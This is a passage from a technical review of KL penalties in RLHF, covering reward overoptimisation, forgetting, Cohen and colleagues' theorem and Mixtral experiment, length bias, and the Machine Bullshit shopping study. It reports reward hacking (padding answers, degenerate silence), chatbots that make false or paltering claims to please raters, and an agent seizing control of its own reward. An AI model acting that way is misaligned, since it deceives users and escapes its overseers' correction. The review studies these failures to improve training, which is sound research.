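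σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2M) ) ).

The part with K is the ceiling from the table. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2M), which is 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons, a larger budget can't help. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit on the gain by less than 40%.

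To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The reward tilt, which they approximated by reweighting the same samples, gave much the same fit.

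The data support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. As in the 2022 study, a reward model stood in for people. The experiment didn't train any policies, so it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning peaks at the same budget.

### Reward shift and clipped penalties

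The proxy's training data may also come from different models or prompts than the responses it later scores. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call the resulting error *reward shift*. They bound it by the reward model's typical error on its training data multiplied by a coverage factor, as in the previous section's bound. They show that this factor is at most the product of two others, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If each is 3, errors can grow ninefold, but the KL penalty measures only the change in responses.

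They also study clipping, a common way to stabilise the penalty. A few sampled responses with extreme log ratios can make the divergence estimate very noisy, so some developers clip each log ratio to lie between −τ and τ. A lower τ reduces the noise but changes the objective, and Tang and colleagues point out that collecting more data doesn't remove this mismatch.

Clipping affects the responses that matter most here. In the heavy-tailed example, training raised the probability of some responses from 10^(−12) to 0.001, a log ratio of 20.7. Clipping at τ = 5 lowers the measured divergence from 0.02 nats to 0.004. The penalty can then never exceed 5β, so with β = 0.05, any policy that gains more than 0.25 in average reward scores higher than the reference policy on the clipped objective, however far it has moved.

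Liu and colleagues showed that, even without clipping, the penalty in the code may differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms their result that the plain log ratio imposes no penalty when used as a loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adds that the estimator usually used in GRPO made training unstable because its exponential term magnifies large log ratios. To find out how far a policy has moved, a developer should therefore measure the unclipped divergence separately, on fresh responses.

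## Prompts and situations outside training

The penalised objective averages over training prompts, but users will send others, and an exact measurement of the divergence still describes only the prompts used to measure it. Even if training covered every possible prompt, the penalty would measure only movement from the reference policy, so a policy that stayed close would also keep the reference policy's behaviour in situations for which the reference policy had no good precedent.

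### When divergence on some prompts limits divergence on others

The average divergence over the training prompts can be small even when the model changes a lot on a few of them, and a small average does not by itself limit how much the model changes on prompts that never occur in training.

The link between trained and untrained prompts comes from the network's shared weights. For a small change Δ in the weights, the average divergence on a set of prompts A is

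KL_A ≈ ½ · ΔᵀF_AΔ,

where the matrix F_A describes how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's responses to those prompts. For another set of prompts B, it follows that

KL_B ≤ κ · KL_A, where κ is the largest value of ΔᵀF_BΔ / ΔᵀF_AΔ

over the directions in which training moves the weights. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, call κ the transfer coefficient and prove a bound of this kind for a related penalty.

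Suppose one of those directions affects medical answers 100 times as much as answers to the training prompts, by this measure, and no other direction has a higher ratio. Then κ is 100, and 0.002 nats on the training prompts allows up to 0.2 nats on the medical ones. If a direction affects only the medical answers, κ is infinite and movement along that direction doesn't change the penalty.

The approximation holds only near the reference policy. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, within about 120 updates of reinforcement learning, the policy had left the region where they could guarantee the approximation's accuracy. We therefore have to rely mainly on experiments to find out whether we can infer much about other prompts from the divergence on training prompts.

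### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with on-policy reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier abilities.

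To look for a cause of the loss of earlier abilities during further training, researchers used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to label digits and items of clothing, and was then trained only on whether a digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could get full marks. The divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much accuracy the network lost on clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

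For the language models, the divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert finds it surprising that divergence measured on new prompts predicts losses on old tasks, and recommends measuring it as a practical way to estimate forgetting. However, the 96% figure he quotes comes from the small classifier. Both figures are for forward KL. Reverse KL, which the penalty uses, explained slightly less of the variation on the classifier, at 93%.

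Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original policy. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the size of the divergence than on the training algorithm.

They argue that reinforcement learning has the advantage because it reinforces responses the model already gives. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the closest policy that always succeeds keeps the successful responses in the same proportions. Its divergence from the reference is −ln p, or 1.39 nats for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. They prove that training converges to this policy under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. In practice training can miss it, as in the runs where GX-Chen and colleagues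 saw the model collapse onto one of two equally rewarded outputs.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. In the classifier, training steps that caused a larger divergence also tended to point more directly towards higher error on clothing, but this correlation doesn't explain the disruption.

### Whether the penalty itself prevents forgetting

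The reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, so they are better evidence for on-policy training than for the penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty by running GRPO with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Forgetting was about the same either way, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. The researchers attribute GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model generated at the start of each pass also caused little forgetting.

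The relationship between divergence and forgetting was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A Qwen model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions diverged by 3.0 and lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. The same model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles diverged by 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. Longer responses to the puzzles may account for some of that difference, but the same pattern also appeared within a single task. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on general knowledge, training on its own answers produced less divergence but more forgetting than training on another model's answers.

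All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. A learned reward for warmth or agreement might change behaviour on other prompts more than a reward for correct arithmetic does.

### A bound on forgetting

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, give a theorem under the heading "Forgetting is controlled by KL drift". For any score between 0 and 1,

|change in average score| ≤ E[ √(2 · KL) ].

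This is Pinsker's inequality with a constant twice as large as necessary, applied to each prompt and then averaged over the evaluation prompts, where the model might have forgotten something. In their experiment, though, Khan and colleagues measured the divergence on prompts from the new task. Forgetting rose steadily with that divergence, which supports the finding in *RL's Razor*, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. They would need a limit on κ to get from the divergence on new-task prompts to the divergence on evaluation prompts.

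The bound is also too loose to explain why models forget so little. The smallest divergence that Chen and colleagues report for GRPO is 0.4. Even if the divergence were equally small on the other tasks, the sharper form of Pinsker's inequality would allow scores there to change by up to 45 percentage points, whereas they fell by only 0.5.

### Drift under KL-regularised fine-tuning

A penalty on training prompts has a clearer effect when it accompanies supervised fine-tuning, which otherwise changes models much more than reinforcement learning does. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics or programming and then tested 15 other aspects of their behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 5.0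 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for GRPO with checkable rewards. Safety, factuality and controllability were often among the areas that changed most.

Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to the supervised fine-tuning of two models with 3 billion parameters and varied its coefficient. The average drift over 112 detailed measures fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 4.26 with β = 0.05, 3.80 with β = 0.1 and 2.29 with β = 0.5. A penalty computed on mathematics and programming data therefore halved the drift on quite different prompts, but only at a fairly high coefficient. Without a penalty, improvements were about as common as deteriorations, and they note that the penalty pulls both back towards the reference.

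*Objective Matters* (2026) reports a stronger effect for one group of traits. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed more often with statements expressing narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. With a KL penalty, its agreement with these statements barely changed.

The penalty can also hold back the learning that developers want. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examines fine-tuning that passes on an unwanted trait, and includes a sweep over the weight on the KL penalty:

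| Weight on the KL penalty | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

A penalty on the unwanted trait alone cut misaligned answers to about 6% and left task accuracy at 99.9%. This method requires knowing which trait to watch. The KL penalty works without that knowledge, but it restricts everything.

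The effect of a given penalty coefficient also varies between datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 37% on mathematics before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on invented news articles, it scored 24% without a penalty and 36% with a penalty of β = 0.1. After fine-tuning on biomedical documents instead, it scored 30% without the penalty and 28% with it.

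### Losses that an average hides

A model's average score across benchmarks can stay level while one ability drops sharply. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen vision-language models on one new domain at a time. Accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67%, but scores on science and reasoning rose in the same runs, so the overall average barely moved. Every method they compared, including GRPO with a KL penalty, led to a drop of at least 36% on some benchmark. Text-only models forgot little, so the problem may be worse for models that process images.

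A language model assigns probabilities to users' prompts as well as to responses, but the KL penalty normally applies only to responses, so the probabilities of prompts can also drift. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) held the KL budget for responses fixed and found that the divergence over prompts kept rising while the divergence over responses stayed nearly flat. The model can therefore keep changing even when the divergence over responses is nearly flat, though this finding doesn't show that the answers got worse.

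### Computing the penalty on other prompts

The KL penalty needs no labels or reward, so developers can also compute it on prompts outside the training set, choosing any on which they want behaviour to stay the same. In a preliminary experiment, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about its own behaviour and penalised divergence on ordinary chat data. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged.

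Kumar and colleagues penalise changes in the model's next-token predictions on sequences of random tokens, counting a change to a similar token as smaller than a change to an unrelated one. Across three training domains and three model sizes, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. With enough sequences, random tokens worked at least as well as a carefully chosen set of real examples. Real examples protect against change in the directions they cover, while random text is slightly sensitive to changes in many directions. In their theory, however, random text is not enough to protect abilities close to the new task.

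Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead prepare a model for later fine-tuning by maximising the lowest average reward that any policy within ρ nats could have. For small ρ, this amounts to maximising

E[r] − √(2ρ · Var(r)).

The second term is the negative of the largest gain from a small step, so a model whose responses all score about equally well has less to lose. In one test, models were trained on mathematics and then on programming. The model prepared in this way kept 22% higher accuracy on mathematics than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The guarantee covers the average over prompts, so later fine-tuning may still greatly change the results on a few prompts.

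### Closeness to an imitator

If developers could control the divergence on every prompt, the policy would stay close to the reference policy everywhere. Whether that is reassuring depends on the reference policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the reference policy is a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. Models pretrained on human text or fine-tuned on human-written answers roughly fit this description.

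Training an imitator makes the people's actual behaviour probable, which keeps KL(people‖imitator) small. The penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small. Together, they don't ensure that KL(policy‖people) is small, because KL divergences, unlike ordinary distances, don't obey the triangle inequality.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the people always choose tails, but the imitator has seen only finitely many choices and gives heads a probability of 1%. Then KL(people‖imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero. But KL(policy‖people) is infinite, because the policy chooses heads 1% of the time and the people never do. The same construction works however small the limits on the first two divergences are.

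A 1% chance of heads is harmless, but the danger in a real system depends on how much probability the imitator assigns to harmful behaviour and how far the policy must diverge from the imitator to raise that probability.

### Unprecedented situations

For the second part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues assume an ideal imitator that applies Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and shorter programs start with more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

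For any hypothesis about the people and any event E that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis under which people behave the same way until E occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. Its program is Δ bits longer, because it also has to describe E, the reward and a search for high-reward actions. Both hypotheses have predicted all past behaviour equally well, so the data can't have lowered the second's weight relative to the first's, and it still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's weight.

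When E occurs, the imitator must therefore give the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that always follows this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats in total, however long it continues.

The main theorem applies to any reward and any unprecedented event. Once the event has happened, some policy gets arbitrarily close to the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays within a bound. The bound is smaller when the event, the reward and the level of reward sought can be described more briefly, and it doesn't depend on how safely the people being imitated behaved. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

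If Δ were 1,000 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 693 nats. That is far more than the 10 nats a developer might allow for one response, but over a million responses it averages only 0.0007 nats each. The theorem is therefore a much stronger warning for an agent with one long history than for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh. Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that could earn near-maximal reward only by taking control of how people reward it.

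They don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up absolute changes in probability, only reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference.

### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave similarly, using a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. A policy trained with PPO wrote the teacher's lines. The original Mixtral, an open model trained only on next-token prediction, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. The reward for each student reply was its positivity, scored from 0 to 1 by a sentiment classifier.

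In one experiment, the network design prevented the policy's total divergence over each 256-token conversation from exceeding a budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Short turns also let the policy fit more rewards into the conversation, and it switched from double to single spacing for the same reason. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't always stay silent.

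Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, the original model also predicts more of them, so further empty replies add very little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20. Divergence per token had fallen, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

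GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcript over the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and over the 20-nat policy's in 89%. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the policy is probably further from the people in the training data than from the model that imitates them.

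This supports the claim that a policy can amplify a simple, unlikely behaviour with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the claim that high-reward behaviour is simple because it maximises the reward, since silence would be simple under any reward. A classroom conversation was also not an unprecedented event.

### How far the argument reaches

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm and that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure precisely. But they argue that Solomonoff induction represents very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem there should make developers wary as real models come closer to it. Models have become much more capable since then, so there is less reason to think they are too weak to show the failure, but this doesn't mean they assign probabilities in the way the theorem requires.

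The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists. As with the rare, extreme rewards in the previous section, training may never sample the behaviour, but an agent that can plan might find a high-reward strategy it never encountered in training. The theorem matters because developers use the penalty when they don't fully trust the reward. If they could define a reward that was safe to maximise, they would have no reason to fear a near-optimal policy.

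### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, instead of averaging over them. Suppose people never choose heads under one hypothesis and choose it 2% of the time under another. Heads then gets a probability of 0 and tails gets 98%. The remaining 2% is the probability that the imitator stops and asks a person what to do. In an unprecedented situation, where the hypotheses disagree widely, it would ask much more often.

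If the set of hypotheses the imitator keeps includes the true description of the people it imitates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. KL(policy‖imitator) is then at least as large as KL(policy‖people), so limiting the first also limits the second. An action the people would never take has zero probability under the imitator, so no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it. Adjusting how many hypotheses to keep can make the chance that the true one is missing arbitrarily small. The guarantee rules out only actions the people would never take, so the policy may still repeat their ordinary mistakes, such as sometimes giving the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower.

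The imitator asks less often as it learns, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but the decline can be slow. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.34), for example, it would still be about 1% after a million steps. People would have to remain available throughout to answer. Keeping a policy close to human behaviour may also limit how far it can surpass human performance.

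The method isn't yet practical because computing the set of plausible hypotheses is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no way to test the proposal on a language model. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. If the models all missed the same possibility, they would agree and the system would act without asking.

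## Style and truthfulness in models trained on preferences

Responses in a general preference dataset differ in many ways at once, including length, layout, tone and accuracy. The covariance formula predicts which of these will change for a given reward, but most researchers have instead trained models and looked at the results. Most used a single fixed KL penalty and few reported the divergence, so their results usually show the combined effect of the data and the penalty.

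### Length as a substitute for quality

Models usually write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement comes from length alone. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets: human comparisons of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). In the standard runs, which used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04, average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

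To separate the effect of length from other changes, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins accounted for only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

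reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the original supervised model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward and a KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
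| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the supervised model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With a KL penalty, the length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for human raters, and they may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the supervised model were longer than those from PPO with the length reward and the penalty, yet the supervised model's answers won less often.

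The third row is a rare test of the penalty itself. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became even longer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding has a high KL divergence, so a penalised model has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. In that case, the penalty improved the answers in a way that the reward alone did not encourage.

They also tripled the coefficient, to 0.12, for PPO with the learned reward. Answers on WebGPT then averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but the lengths on Stack and RLCD hardly changed. On all three datasets, the answers won only 43 to 45% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. The share of the reward gain that didn't come from length rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack, but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD. The stronger penalty made the gain smaller but did not consistently change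 the share due to length. This roughly matches the weak-training formula, in which β divides every change equally.

The main source of the length bias was the reward model. In the WebGPT data, annotators preferred the longer answer in only 56% of comparisons, but among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The reward models had learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. A feature that only weakly predicts choices can therefore dominate the reward if it is much easier to learn than other features.

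Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the supervised model, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Tripling the KL penalty had not made answers shorter than the supervised model's. Balancing worked less well on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing, and on RLCD, where most of the correlation with length remained.

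Length bias isn't inevitable. A reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons slightly favoured shorter answers, and PPO with that reward didn't lengthen them. DPO, however, lengthened answers on all three original datasets. On WebGPT, they went from 100 to 164 tokens.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that a reward model's scores rise almost linearly with length for short answers, then flatten, and sometimes fall slightly for very long ones. Deducting a fixed amount per token, as some existing remedies do, would therefore penalise long answers too heavily. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with that prediction.

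In their HH-RLHF test data, the preferred response is the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a reward model could reach 58% accuracy just by counting words. Correcting the reward model made it less accurate on pairs where the longer response was preferred, more accurate on the rest, and slightly less accurate overall. When Zhao and colleagues used the corrected model to relabel pairs for DPO or to choose the best of eight responses, answers became less verbose and length-adjusted win rates improved. These experiments do not test the effect of the KL penalty's size, because the DPO runs all used β = 0.1 and best-of-eight selection has no KL penalty.

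### Which internal features training relies on

Other kinds of style are harder to measure than length. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for them inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, as Movva and colleagues did, but applied them to the activations at one layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the resulting features have a short text description. The researchers froze the model and trained only a small adapter that strengthens or weakens some of these features at each token, so everything the training changes is visible as a list of features.

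The adapter learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI, using an objective called SimPO (simple preference optimisation):

loss = −log σ( (β/|a|) · log π(a|x) − (β/|b|) · log π(b|x) − γ ).

Here a is the chosen response, b is the rejected one, |a| and |b| are their lengths in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should lead. The formula resembles the DPO loss but doesn't contain π_ref, so its β only scales the log probabilities and doesn't keep the model close to an earlier version. The experiment therefore shows which changes the comparisons favour, but can't show how a KL penalty affects those changes.

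A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. *Style features* concern things like Markdown, lists and punctuation, and *alignment features* concern ideas like ethics, safety and honesty. The table gives each group's share of the active features.

| Model and feature group | Share before | Share after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, style | 19.4% | 49.5% | +155% |
| 2B, alignment | 22.8% | 12.9% | −44% |
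| 9B, style | 11.7% | 41.7% | +256% |
| 9B, alignment | 19.2% | 8.8% | −54% |

A feature can be active often without contributing much, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss again.

| Steering | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
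| Without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style features undid 58% of the improvement, and switching off the alignment features undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Style mattered more in both models, but more than half of the larger model's improvement remained when both groups were off, so that part must have come from other features.

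The researchers also trained new adapters that could not change the style features. The loss reached 3.90 for the smaller model and 2.62 for the larger one, which is close to the 2.46 with all features available. They conclude that precise control over style is "causally necessary" for maximising the reward. That seems too strong for the larger model, which could satisfy the comparisons almost as well by other means, even if style was apparently an easy way to lower the loss.

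The full adapters also damaged the models' writing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the larger one. Without style features, it rose only to 2.9% and 5.6%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values because no KL penalty constrained it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training an adapter with a penalty. The lack of a penalty isn't enough to explain the damage by itself, because a 9B model fully fine-tuned with SimPO had no penalty either, and it scored 77.8% on school mathematics, compared with 75.7% for the original model and zero for the model with the adapter.

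The study has other limits. Its classifier agreed only moderately with human labels, and the experiments changed only one layer in each of two fairly small models. The alignment group is also a poor stand-in for accuracy. A feature described as "honesty" may respond to text about honesty, and a model doesn't need that feature to give the right year for the Eiffel Tower. The results show that training favoured formatting over ethical concepts, but not necessarily over factual accuracy.

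### Misleading claims and satisfied customers

Finding out how preference training affects a model's claims requires comparing them with the information the model was given. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for chatbots that advise shoppers. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

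The trained models came from *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025). In each scenario, the chatbot has a list of the features of three products, and the shopper has a firm requirement, such as an 8K screen, but can't see the list. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper. It read a conversation with each of two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfying one, without finding out whether the product it had picked met the requirement. The comparisons could therefore test only whether advice sounded good, not whether it was true. *RLHS* then trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B models on 10,000 such comparisons, using PPO or DPO. Both methods had a KL penalty, but the paper gives neither its coefficient nor the resulting divergence.

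The next table shows how often the Llama-3 chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the required feature.

| What the chatbot's list showed | Claimed before training | Claimed after training | Lowest cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 0.07 |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 0.93 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 0.86 |

The last column uses the earlier formula to calculate the KL divergence needed to change a behaviour's rate. The models' true divergence was probably larger, since their wording also changed and the rates will have differed between scenarios. But raising the rate of false claims from one case in eight to two in three requires less than one nat per response, far less than Ziegler and colleagues had allowed, so a KL budget of ordinary size would not have prevented the change.

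Meanwhile, satisfaction rose. More than 80% of the trained model's responses got the top rating from the simulated evaluator, a 48% increase.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. For each scenario they asked it a multiple-choice question about the product and recorded the probability p that it gave to the feature being present. They compared this with y, which is 1 if the chatbot told the shopper that the feature was present and 0 if it told them that it wasn't. Their *Bullshit Index* is

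1 − |correlation between p and y|.

The index is 0 when the model's claims exactly follow its multiple-choice answers or consistently contradict them, because in both cases the claims depend on what the model takes to be true. It is 1 when the claims and answers are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The multiple-choice answers stayed much closer to the facts than the claims did, so the model could still identify the truth but reported it less often.

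The study also counted four kinds of misleading language: *empty rhetoric* (fluent text without substance), *weasel words* (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement), *paltering* (true statements used to create a false impression) and *unverified claims* (assertions without evidence). The tests included the shopping scenarios, a set of political questions, and BullshitEval, a new benchmark of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant. The table gives the increases after training.

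| Kind of language | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop, and also less certain. A language model did the labelling, and it matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but those raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement).

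Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression on the shoppers' outcomes, it lowered their benefit by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after, on a scale where −1 means buying an unsuitable product and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable one. A rater who checks each sentence for errors would miss it, because every sentence is true.

The feedback measured only immediate satisfaction rather than general preferences, and the shopper had no way to check a claim, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a general chatbot. As a control, *RLHS* includes a second set of runs in which the simulated shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before choosing between the shops. For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, the average benefit to the shopper was −0.71 with immediate feedback and +0.18 with hindsight. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the information behind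 the comparisons.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a Llama-3 chatbot trained by DPO on one kind of feedback or the other. Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

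### Truthfulness scores before and after training

Evidence on whether preference training generally makes models less truthful is mixed. If it did, their scores on TruthfulQA should fall, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments, for example, DPO raised the score.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) report one of the clearest declines in truthfulness. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, and then applied either PPO with β = 0.05 or DPO with β = 0.1. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. They didn't vary β or report the divergence.

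Most of the fall in accuracy came from supervised fine-tuning, before the KL-penalised stage began. The fine-tuned model was also the reference policy. A stronger penalty would have kept the final model closer to this less accurate reference, so it could not have restored the lost accuracy.

Other behaviours changed in other directions with the same data and penalty. The models failed to recognise immoral actions 57% of the time before training and about 40% after. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%, again mostly in supervised fine-tuning. Leaks of private information rose by 12%, mostly from PPO and DPO.

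The results of Ferrao and colleagues differ even between two models of the same family. None of these runs had a KL penalty.

| Training on UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA, 2B model | TruthfulQA, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| SimPO, whole model | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| SimPO, adapter | 56.1% | 62.1% |
| SimPO, adapter without style features | 60.1% | 62.8% |

Preventing the adapter from using style features raised the score for both models, though only slightly for the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training optimises for style instead of truthfulness. But fine-tuning the whole 2B model, with no restriction on style, gave the highest score in its column, so training that strongly favours style evidently doesn't have to lower the score.

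Training on shopping advice also affected performance on unrelated tests. In *RLHS*, training Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback lowered its accuracy at recognising made-up answers on the HaluEval benchmark from 57% to 50% for general questions and from 58% to 51% for summaries, but hardly changed it for dialogue. After training on hindsight feedback, all three scores were slightly above the original model's.

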